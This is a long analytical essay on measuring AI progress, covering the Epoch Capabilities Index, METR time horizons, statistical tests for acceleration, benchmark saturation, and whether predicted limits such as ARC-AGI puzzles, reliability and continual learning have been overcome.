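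To estimate how much progress doesn't depend on lower loss, Ivanov fitted a formula that predicts a reasoning model's capability score from its base model's loss and its release date. Among models with the same loss, the score rose by 6.9 points a year. The best open models improved by 13.3 points a year overall, so about 52% of their rate of progress didn't require a lower loss (95% confidence interval: 35% to 75%). The formula doesn't separate better reinforcement learning from other things that improved over the same period, such as using more computation on each answer. Ivanov also warns that the result may not apply to the leading closed models.

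Even for pretraining alone, equal falls in loss need not bring equal gains in ability. *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* compares loss to human reaction time, which is related to intelligence but not linearly. According to 机器之心, METR found that the Epoch Capabilities Index had not sped up as much as the fall in OpenAI's loss, so a forecaster can't assume that abilities are now improving seven times as fast.

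## Statistical tests for turning points in benchmark scores

Pretraining loss doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning, so researchers who want to know whether AI capabilities have started improving faster look for a change in the slope of benchmark scores over time. A single benchmark is rarely useful for long enough to show one. Most models score near zero when it is new, and within a few years, sometimes months, the best models get nearly everything right.

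### Putting many benchmarks on one scale

The Epoch Capabilities Index joins many short records into a long one. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which resembles the way exam boards compare students who sat different papers. It gives each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and assumes that the model's score on the benchmark is

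score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

A model scores 50% when its capability equals the benchmark's difficulty. Each benchmark has its own slope, α, which sets how quickly scores rise with capability. On Ho and colleagues' original scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and GPT-5 has 2.65. The table shows the scores the formula predicts for both models on three imaginary benchmarks with a slope of 3.

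| Difficulty of the benchmark | GPT-4o's score | GPT-5's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 2 | 33% | 88% |
| 4 | 0.1% | 1.7% |

Only the middle benchmark separates the two models clearly. Researchers can still place a model tested on only some of the benchmarks, as long as other models' scores link those benchmarks to the rest.

Ho and colleagues fitted model capabilities and benchmark difficulties and slopes to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit uses no release dates, so it doesn't assume any trend over time. The estimated capabilities of leading models still rose by about 0.55 a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. The published index rescales the estimates so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150.

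METR measures difficulty in human working time instead. It pays experts to attempt each task and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs each model six times on each task and fits a curve, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, and β sets how sharply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The model's 50% time horizon, h, is the task length at which it has a 50% chance of success. If h is two hours and β is 1, the model has an 80% chance on a 30-minute task and a 20% chance on an eight-hour one.

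The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, which models usually finish several times faster than people. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or freelancer could do in two hours, because the experts lack a regular employee's background. The tasks are mostly self-contained work in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. When METR introduced the measure in March 2025, it found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019.

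### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (April 2026) is the most careful test for a turning point so far. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon, an index based on several mathematics benchmarks, and one based on WeirdML, which gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. For each measure, Epoch AI compared eight curves.

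| Curve | Formula | How progress goes |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | y = a + bt | Constant pace |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | One pace for reasoning models and another for the rest |
| Piecewise line | A line with at most one bend | Constant pace that may change once |
| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Slight acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | Steady acceleration |
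| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p | Acceleration that depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct) | Ever faster acceleration |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | Infinite at time t₀ |

The analysis uses the logarithm of time horizons, so even a straight line fitted to them represents exponential growth. None of the eight statistical models is an S-curve, and only the reasoning split and the piecewise line could show a slowdown.

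A curve with more parameters nearly always fits past data better, so Epoch AI used hindcasting, as did the studies of technology costs described earlier. For the Epoch Capabilities Index, the first forecasts used only models released up to June 2024, and each later round added one more model. The main comparison, which Epoch AI chose in advance, covered the six months after each cutoff.

Frequent releases can look like faster progress, so Epoch AI also prepared the data in four ways, one of which filled in the days between record-setting models. The broad conclusions held in all four. Epoch AI also checked whether leaving out a few observations would change which curve ranked first, though it describes this check as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

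On three of the four measures, progress clearly sped up relative to a single straight line from 2023 onward. The reasoning split was the best curve across those three. Reasoning models started with a one-time jump in performance, and their line then rose two to three times as fast as the line for other models. Several of the accelerating curves predicted almost as well on individual measures, so the results can't establish a precise growth rate or whether the faster pace is constant.

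WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. Epoch AI suggests that developers have not aimed their reinforcement learning at such a restricted setting. But the WeirdML data cover only about a year of models released before reasoning models, so it is a weak test.

The reasoning split describes the acceleration well, and it has an advantage over the other curves because it uses a fact about each model besides its release date. But forecasters could not have used it to predict the acceleration, because nobody could have fitted the second line before OpenAI released o1-preview, the first reasoning model, in September 2024.

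The label "reasoning model" also covers several changes. Within a few months, developers used more reinforcement learning, gave models more computation for each answer, and had them write out their reasoning, so the effects of these changes can't be distinguished in the curves.

### Why the kind of task matters

The three measures that accelerated draw mostly on programming and mathematics. A program can check answers in both fields, so both are convenient to measure and to train on. The acceleration could therefore mean that models became more capable in general, or that developers learned to train directly on the kinds of tasks in benchmarks. If the second is true, a forecaster could extend the curve for software but not for choosing a research direction, where it may take years to learn whether a choice was right.

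Recent tests of judgment somewhat favor the second interpretation. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two models with the highest scores on its index.

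These tests measure how good the models are now, not how fast they are improving, and an ability that is far behind can still be growing quickly. In 2025 METR examined nine benchmarks in fields that included robotics, self-driving and scientific reasoning, and found growth rates broadly similar to the original seven-month doubling, though the starting levels differed widely. To learn whether judgment has also accelerated, researchers would have to give the same judgment tasks to models released in several different years.

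### The S-curve of February 2026

Epoch AI asked whether progress had sped up. Two months earlier, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026) had argued that METR's data were just as consistent with a coming plateau. The paper fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and placed the inflection point at June 6, 2025, eight months before the paper came out.

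The S-curve fitted much better than METR's exponential, with an average squared error of 27 compared with 340. But Ge and colleagues chose the S-curve to minimize this same error, calculated from the horizons themselves, whereas METR fits their logarithms. Missing a two-hour horizon by 10% adds 144 squared minutes to the total, while missing a one-minute horizon by 10% adds only 0.01. The last few models therefore largely determine the S-curve. Ge and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair.

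Their second model gives a reason to expect a plateau. It treats the underlying language model and its training in reasoning as separate technologies whose effects multiply:

horizon = γ₁ × base × (1 + γ₂ × reasoning)

Base and reasoning each follow an S-curve over time, γ₁ and γ₂ are constants, and reasoning is zero for models without it. If the base part triples and the part in brackets quadruples, the horizon becomes twelve times as long. In the fitted model, base abilities passed their inflection point in November 2024, and reasoning abilities would pass theirs in June 2026.

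On this account, larger models and more data drove progress until further scaling became too expensive. Developers then added reasoning, which improved rapidly because it was new, so overall capability kept rising. Once reasoning matures, progress will level off unless another breakthrough of similar size arrives. Anyone who extends METR's trend line is therefore assuming, perhaps unknowingly, that new breakthroughs will keep arriving in time to sustain it.

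Ge and colleagues also prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, then more slowly as each curve levels off, and finally stops. The product's percentage growth is roughly the sum of the curves' percentage growth rates, each of which declines throughout, so it can only fall. This simplified version therefore can't produce the acceleration that Epoch AI found. The fitted model can, because the 1 in the brackets allows reasoning to begin with almost no effect.

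### What happened next

GPT-5, released two months after the supposed inflection, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. Given the reported error, the curve misses none of the 15 models by more than about 20 minutes. Because the curve's inflection point is at half its ceiling, these figures put the ceiling at little more than five hours.

| Model | METR published its horizon | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
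| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | December 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | about a work week |

Ge and colleagues' data end one model before Claude Opus 4.5, although METR had published that model's horizon, already close to the ceiling, before the paper appeared. Eleven days after the paper's date, METR added Claude Opus 4.6, whose horizon was more than twice the ceiling. Its 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and even the low end was about as high as the ceiling.

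The same model surprised people who expected exponential growth. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, forecast in January that the longest horizon at year-end would be 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40 hours. The long-run trend implied slightly less than 20 hours. By March she thought her software engineering forecasts were much too conservative.

By then METR was running out of difficult tasks. In a February progress report, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original measure had taken people eight hours or less. A larger suite introduced in January was already close to saturation. In May METR began warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. In June it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and still could not put an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR (2026) considered the results consistent with a model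 roughly on trend, and thought Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

On November 20, METR published an updated suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, such as the judgment tasks described above. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by the news site The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a work week, and that horizons are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year, compared with a little over threefold at the original seven-month doubling time.

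These results also count against the two-part model. Its forecast stays close to METR's original exponential until about July 2026 and then falls below it. But assuming a 40-hour work week, GPT-6 Astra's horizon was about twice what the long-run exponential implied for the end of the year. The comparison is rough because the suite changed, but a plateau would have produced a very different result.

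The argument about breakthroughs is harder to refute. Ge and colleagues called continued exponential growth plausible and wanted to show how fragile forecasts of it were, but they never claimed to have a rigorous forecast themselves. A defender could say that reasoning had more room to improve than the data showed, or that another breakthrough arrived in 2026. But unless someone specifies beforehand what would count as a breakthrough, the argument fits any curve, since it can attribute a plateau to a lack of breakthroughs and continued growth to new ones.

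### A forecast from September 2024

Ho and colleagues tested how well a linear trend would have predicted capability scores after reasoning models arrived. They used only the scores available at the start of September 2024, days before o1-preview came out, and extended the trend over the following year. The forecast was slightly too low. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model.

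The date was chosen to make the forecast as hard as possible, so the small error is encouraging for people who extrapolate. A forecaster who knew nothing about reasoning models would still have been roughly right for a year. But the error would have grown over time, because the slope had changed as well as the level.

Ho and colleagues also used a program to estimate the date of the change, which came out as April 2024. By this estimate, capabilities rose by 0.352 per year before that date and 0.689 per year after it. The second rate is 1.95 times the first, just below the doubling they had set as their threshold for detecting an acceleration.

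The estimated bend, in April, came five months before the first reasoning model. Two models without reasoning training, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, set new records for time horizons in between. Reinforcement learning or better data may have been helping before models began to reason at length. The estimated date may also be slightly too early, since a few models on either side can move it by months.

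In tests on simulated data, such a program detected a real doubling in the rate of progress within two to three months when noise was moderate. But when progress had not accelerated, it still raised an alarm 38% of the time on average. If one period in five contained a real acceleration and the program caught every one, only about 40% of its alarms would be correct. Ho and colleagues recommend treating an alarm as a reason to investigate.

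A second turning point may have followed in late 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR studied Anthropic's internal research and concluded that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of about 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks AI's own contribution to research probably caused most of this speedup. Outsiders can't check much of the reasoning because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

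### The vertical axis has no natural unit

A bend is a change in slope, so whether one appears can depend on the scale of the vertical axis. Suppose five successive models score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 7. Progress seems to double in speed after the third model. On another scale that ranks the models identically but halves every distance above 3, they score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, and the bend disappears.

Ho and colleagues compared the two main measures and found that a one-unit rise on their capability scale corresponds to a time horizon about 40 times as long, so progress that is linear on their scale is exponential in hours. Their formula limits the choice of scale by assuming a particular relation between capability and benchmark scores, but they chose that relation for its simplicity.

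Equal ratios of human time are not equal steps in difficulty for AI, even though human time seems like a more natural unit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Difficulty hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but outside that range it rose almost linearly with the logarithm of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

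This correction probably makes the acceleration after 2024 look larger. Ho and colleagues' conversion gives GPT-4, from March 2023, a horizon of about 4 minutes, and the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet about 15 minutes. For much of that period, leading models were in the easy region, where a longer horizon required little extra ability, but the same percentage growth required much more ability once they had passed 30 minutes.

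One way to address the problem of units is to check whether scales built in different ways agree. Epoch AI's three accelerating measures agree to some extent, though all three lean toward mathematics and programming. Another is to choose the unit that fits the question. For example, an employer who wants to know how much labor a model can replace cares about hours, whether or not each added hour is equally hard for the model.

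### Benchmarks made for the models of their day

People usually write a benchmark to be difficult but not hopeless for existing models, and developers then train for the skills it tests. *How to game the METR plot* points out that METR's earlier suite had only 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most for the leading models. Many were cybersecurity puzzles or machine learning exercises, and OpenAI had openly prioritized those skills. Solving one or two more of the 14 tasks could lengthen a model's time horizon considerably.

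The Epoch Capabilities Index combines benchmarks, so it depends less on any one of them, but it doesn't remove a bias they share. Splitting one benchmark into two similar halves also gives its questions almost twice the weight in the index, even though the split adds no new data.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares benchmark results with data from real work inside AI companies. At an 80% success rate, time horizons estimated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for the same model and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's trend predict.

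Some of the gap in levels comes from the 80% threshold. If more than a fifth of the jobs that employees give a model are impossible or badly described, no model can reach 80%. METR warns that its tasks are cleaner than most paid work. The difference in growth is a more serious problem for extending the curve, but it covers only four months at one company.

Saturation adds to these difficulties. When a model solves nearly every task, its horizon depends on the few it fails, and small decisions by researchers can affect the estimate. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one mistake in the statistical model lowered recent horizons by up to 20% and earlier ones by less. A saturated suite can also produce a false plateau.

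Adding longer tasks helps but brings a new source of error, because METR more often has to estimate how long people would take on them. If the estimates are too high, measured horizons can jump even if the models haven't improved. METR can check for this by running older models on both the old and new suites.

The doubling time is less sensitive than the horizons to errors in the human times. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, recalculated both while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, but a consistent error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that affects every model equally shifts the whole trend line without changing its slope. The slope could still be wrong if METR recruited more skilled people for the harder tasks, which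 ErnestScribbler could not test without more data.

### Whether a bend can reveal a new paradigm

A bend in the curve isn't enough to show a change of paradigm. The clearest bend in the record coincided with the arrival of reasoning models. Ho and colleagues call that arrival a paradigm shift, but by the four tests applied earlier, the models are a new trajectory on the same transformer design. The possible second bend, in late 2025, requires even less change in method, because AI that helps with research can speed up ordinary refinement. Deep learning was a change of paradigm, yet its arrival caused no ten-year jump in image recognition.

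A bend is more useful as a sign that something in the recipe changed, which researchers should then identify. Epoch AI's split between reasoning and non-reasoning models is better evidence than a bend because it connects the faster progress to a property of the models. The earlier comparison of GPT-4o and o3 is better still because it largely isolates the effect of what OpenAI did after pretraining. To explain the 2026 speedup this way, outsiders would need pairs of models that differ in one known respect, and the companies have not published them.

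## Problems named in advance as beyond current methods

A performance curve can't show whether AI has gained an ability that researchers thought it lacked. Checking that requires a record of what they said beforehand. Six dated statements are prominent enough to be worth checking:

- November 2019: François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles that test whether a system can find a rule from a few examples. He wrote that it "does not appear to be approachable by any existing machine learning technique".
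- January 2022: LeCun said on a podcast that no text explains that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and that even a "GPT-5000" would never learn it.
- March 2022: Marcus wrote that deep learning is at its best when people need only "rough-ready results, where stakes are low and perfect results optional". He thought reliable reasoning would also require explicit manipulation of symbols.
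- March 2025: The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a survey of 475 people, mostly academics. Of these, 76% thought that scaling up current AI approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at nearly everything.
- June 2025: The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote that language models "don't get better over time the way a human would".
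- November 2025: Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI who now runs a rival company, said that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people".

The survey is the hardest to check, because it gave no date and "current AI approaches" is vague. OpenAI had released its first reasoning model only six months before the results came out. Two respondents could both have answered "unlikely" and meant different things if only one of them counted reinforcement learning as a current approach. The survey records what researchers expected, but nothing that has happened since can confirm or refute those expectations.

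The other five statements concern particular abilities. The table also includes original mathematics, because of the Riemann hypothesis.

| Ability | Solved by December 2026? | Did it need a new method? |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a rule from a few examples | Yes, in puzzles | A new kind of training, but the same network design |
| Exploring an unfamiliar world and planning in it | Yes in small games, no in the physical world | Apparently not, for the games |
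| Reliable reasoning | Nearly, on simple text questions, but less so on images | No, though symbolic tools help |
| Original mathematics | Yes, with an expert steering and a computer checking | No sign of one |
| Learning on the job | No | Unknown |
| Learning from little data | No | Unknown |

### Finding a rule from a few examples

Chollet defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, so he wanted problems on which knowledge and practice would help little. Each of his puzzles shows a few pairs of colored grids. The solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The set is now called ARC-AGI-1 and has had two successors.

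| Benchmark | What it was built to measure | Early score | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | Finding a simple rule | About 20%, winner of a 2020 contest | 87.5%, OpenAI's o3, December 2024 |
| ARC-AGI-2 (2025) | Combining several rules | About 3%, o3, spring 2025 | 91.25%, winner of the 2026 contest |
| ARC-AGI-3 (2026) | Exploring, working out a goal and planning | 0.5%, Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026 | 70.3% or 100%, GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |

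The first contest winner tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. Language models did badly for years, even as they grew, and according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), models without reasoning training still do poorly on ARC-AGI-1. The breakthroughs came in 2024 from two other techniques, reasoning models and test-time training, which adjusts a network's weights using the test puzzle's own examples and reached 53.5%.

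Chollet was therefore right that bigger pretraining runs would not be enough, but wrong, or at least too sweeping, about existing techniques. The transformer was already two years old when he published his puzzles. Vakde's *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents* describes training a small transformer from scratch on about a thousand puzzles, including the examples from the test puzzles. The training cost 67 cents, and the model scored 44%.

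The second benchmark kept the format, but its designers chose puzzles that would not be solved by trying every combination (*ARC-AGI-2*, 2025). An ARC-AGI-2 puzzle takes people about 300 seconds on average, compared with 30 for the original. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winning score in the yearly contest rose from 24% in 2025 to 91.25% in 2026.

High scores on these two benchmarks may partly reflect training on similar puzzles. A developer can have a model invent and solve such puzzles, check the solutions with a program, train on the successful reasoning, and repeat this millions of times. The ARC Prize Foundation believes that something like this has happened, by accident or on purpose. During one test, Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's standard color codes "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" in its reasoning, although the prompt mentioned neither the codes nor the benchmark.

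### ARC-AGI-3 and its two scores

ARC-AGI-3 consists of 135 small games played on a 64-by-64 grid. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The designers made the 110 private games deliberately unlike the 25 public ones, so practice on the public games should help less. The score for each level depends on how many moves the player makes:

level score = (human moves / AI moves)²

A system that needs twice as many moves as the human reference scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. The reference is a fairly good player. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average human tester scored 48%.

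When ARC Prize launched its game benchmark in March 2026, no leading model reached 1%. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey published that month, said such results suggested "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in one setup and used fewer moves than the typical successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more moves than people even once it could solve the games. This suggests that a very low score on a new benchmark is weak evidence of a fundamental obstacle.

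GPT-6.2 Astra then became the first model to reach 100% on the adapted setup, but it scored only 70.3% on the standard one. On the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it writes in its visible replies. The adapted setup also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and summarizes the conversation when it gets too long.

OpenAI had argued for the second arrangement in July. Its GPT-5.6 Sol had solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in graph theory, but scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. The standard setup at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move and dropped its oldest moves as the record grew. Changing those two settings raised its score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

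The adapted score is better evidence of whether AI can explore and plan. The added features contain no hints about the games, and OpenAI uses the same ones in ChatGPT. A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would play badly too. The standard score is still useful for comparing companies' models, and it reveals a narrower weakness in the models, whose notes omit much of what they have worked out. The choice of setup also mattered more than reasoning effort. Across all effort levels, GPT-6 Astra scored at least 96.7% with the adapted setup and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard one.

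Solving the games does not seem to have required a new method. OpenAI hasn't explained how Astra works, but *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard with an openly available language model, running offline on one graphics card. The system kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs, and nobody trained it on the test games. Frieder credits many complementary choices rather than any single component. However, the system was built for this contest, so its score is weaker evidence of general ability than Astra's.

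### Reliability

Marcus's complaint was about reliability, which a single accuracy figure measures poorly. LeCun gave a mathematical version of it in 2023. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer irretrievably off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is

P = (1 − e)^n

If each token has an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens is correct 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens almost never. LeCun concluded that language models could not escape this accumulation of errors without a major redesign.

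The best evidence on both claims comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a test of 544 questions that most people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many in the foreground have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four close variants. The researchers wrote them between May and July 2026 and kept only those that at least one model of the time got wrong.

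Each model answered every question six times. If c of the six answers were correct, the chance that four answers picked at random from the six are all correct is

C(c,4) / C(6,4)

where C(c,4) is the number of ways to choose four items from c. A model that is right five times out of six has an ordinary accuracy of 83%, but only a 33% chance of being right four times. The strict score multiplies these chances across the four variants, so it measures how often a model would get 16 answers in a row.

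| Model | Accuracy on one try | Strict score | Strict score on vision questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 69.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% | 62.4% |

These results contradict LeCun's formula. Another model, Gemini 4 Neon, wrote an average of 9,852 tokens of reasoning per question and was right 96.8% of the time. If the formula were correct, the model would have to make a mistake less than once in 300,000 tokens. More likely, reasoning models make mistakes and then correct them, which the formula assumes they can't do. Reinforcement learning fixed the problem while keeping the same next-token design.

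Marcus's criticism holds up better, because even the best model fails about one group in thirteen. In 8% of wrong answers, the model solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise instead of answering the question as written, which is the kind of pattern-matching he has criticized for years. But a single person answered only 90.8% of the final set's original questions correctly. Kelly and colleagues did not give people the variants. If human errors were independent, a person would get all four questions in a group right about 68% of the time, so the strict score is not evidence that the best models are less reliable than people.

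Models and people make different kinds of errors. About 73% of the models' wrong answers came from misreading an image, such as miscounting objects or misjudging a direction. People found the image questions the easiest and made more mistakes on logic and letters. Extra reasoning helps little with images. Reducing Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort lowered its strict score by 42.4 points on mathematical and rule-following questions but only 3.1 on vision questions.

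It isn't clear whether the remaining failures reflect a missing ability. A model that fails one question in a group usually gets the other three right, which suggests a slip. But different models tend to fail the same question. In one group about spatial relations, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, which suggests that they share some weakness in vision. Ordinary development has been reducing that weakness, whatever it is. The vision score rose by 16 points between OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November.

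Marcus's proposed remedy has had mixed success. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* presents a purely symbolic program that scored 13.33% on the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for a tiny fraction of a cent each. Combined with the neural network that won the 2025 contest, it reached 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, which is good evidence that the two approaches complement each other. Systems built around language models have since scored about three times as much. Those systems often write and run programs, so they use symbols too, but the model controls when they do so, whereas Marcus expected engineers would have to build the symbolic part in.

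At the end of 2024, Marcus also made a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI. Brundage wins if AI can do at least eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. In September 2026, Marcus wrote that no AI had done any of them, as far as he knew. Two tasks now look closer. One is to learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours, and the other is to turn arbitrary published proofs into a form that a computer can check. But ARC-AGI-3's games are much simpler than most commercial ones, and one enormous proof in Lean doesn't show that AI could translate any proof.

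### The physical world

LeCun's example of the table failed quickly. By 2023, GPT-4 could answer questions about what happens to objects on tables, although it had learned mostly from text. Either some text does explain this, or a model can infer it from many indirect descriptions.

His broader claim, that language models lack the understanding needed to act in the physical world, has held up better. ARC Prize points out that its games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. The games also don't change until the player moves. A robot has to act on imprecise information from its cameras and joints while the world keeps changing, and the visual mistakes in *Humanity's First Exam* would be a serious problem for it.

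World models, LeCun's preferred alternative, have not solved the problem either. Meta reported in 2025 that a robot using its V-JEPA 2 model picked up and placed unfamiliar objects in 65% to 80% of attempts. That was promising for a system with little robot training, but far less reliable than a household or factory needs. Waymo's self-driving cars are still the clearest success in the physical world, and they rely on AI and equipment designed specifically for driving.

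### The Riemann hypothesis as evidence

In April 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation wrote that machines able to adapt efficiently enough to produce "paradigm-shifting innovation" were "still well outside our reach". It argued that reasoning models can automate a field only if they know the field well and a program can check their answers exactly. Alpöge and Claude's proof followed seven months later.

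An unsolved problem is an unusually good test item because there is no solution to memorize. Checking the proof in Lean also rules out lenient marking. OpenAI's models had also produced the cycle double cover result and a proof about the forced Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids.

Mathematics meets both of the foundation's conditions, so the proof fits its account of where reasoning models work, but it fits the remark about innovation much less well. According to Faisal, the ARC Prize team now says that AI can exhaustively work through open problems once someone has formalized them. That understates the result, because Lean can reject invalid steps but can't identify which of the many valid ones lead toward a proof. Choosing those steps is a large part of what mathematicians mean by originality, and according to Alpöge, Claude found a central step.

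As an experiment, the proof lacked a comparison. Nobody knows how far Alpöge would have got with a weaker model, or how far Claude would have got with a less expert guide. Anthropic also hasn't said how many other famous problems Claude attempted without success. Repeating the experiment would no longer help, because future models can read the proof. Better evidence would come from giving several models the same list of open problems, with no human guidance, and reporting every failure.

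### Learning on the job

A new employee makes fewer mistakes by the third month than in the first week. But a language model's weights normally stay fixed after release, so it starts each conversation with the same abilities. Developers work around this by letting it keep notes or giving it a long record of its past work.

In *Continual Learning Bench*, Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026) tested leading models on sequences of realistic tasks where experience should help. The models often inferred too much from their latest observation or failed to reuse what they had learned. Systems designed to manage memory did worse than models that simply kept earlier work in their input.

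*Continual-ARC* (Lenton, Arif and Mahmood, 2026) separates remembering a task from becoming a better learner. It gives a model 200 puzzles based on 25 rules. Each rule returns after a gap with new grids, so the old answers no longer work. The model gets one penalty point for each wrong answer and each example it asks to see, up to 16 points per puzzle. It then attempts new puzzles, some based on the same rules and others on rules it has not seen. The table shows how many penalty points each kind of learning avoided, compared with the same system starting from nothing.

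| Model and how it learned | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, writing its own notes | 12% | 0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, storing the examples it saw | 44% | −2% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, writing notes with expert instructions | 74% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, with its weights updated | 57% | 29% |

Without guidance, GLM-5.3 Flash took notes that helped less than a plain list of old examples. Good instructions made the notes very useful for familiar rules, but the 7% saving on new rules was too small to distinguish from zero. Only changing the weights clearly made a model better at rules it had never seen.

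This result does not quite show a model learning on the job, because Qwen learned by imitating GLM, a stronger model with expert instructions that Qwen never saw. Lenton and colleagues also tried two methods that did not rely on a teacher in this way, and neither worked. Both models are small or inexpensive, so the leading ones might do better.

Different kinds of learning may need different methods. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) found that changing the prompt helped models adapt quickly but left them worse at later tasks. Training models to imitate good answers built up knowledge steadily but was poor at replacing outdated facts. Reinforcement learning handled changed facts best but did worse when the feedback was unreliable.

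Patel's statement therefore still holds. It is harder to say whether a solution would require a new paradigm, because all of these techniques come from ordinary deep learning. Developers might succeed by combining them, or they might find that changing a model's weights every day damages abilities it already has, a problem that neural networks have had since the 1980s.

### Learning from little data

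A child hears or reads perhaps 100 million words by age 13. Meta trained its Llama 3 model on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024, roughly 100,000 times as much. Sutskever argues that even after training on this much data, models are still surprisingly bad at handling situations unlike those they were trained on.

In ARC-AGI-3, Astra learned unfamiliar games in fewer moves than people, but it had already been pretrained on trillions of words, far more than any person has read. The result shows efficient learning after pretraining, so it doesn't contradict his claim about pretraining itself. In the models' defense, human brains also start with the results of hundreds of millions of years of evolution. That may explain part of why people need less data, though evolution can't have prepared anyone for computer programming.

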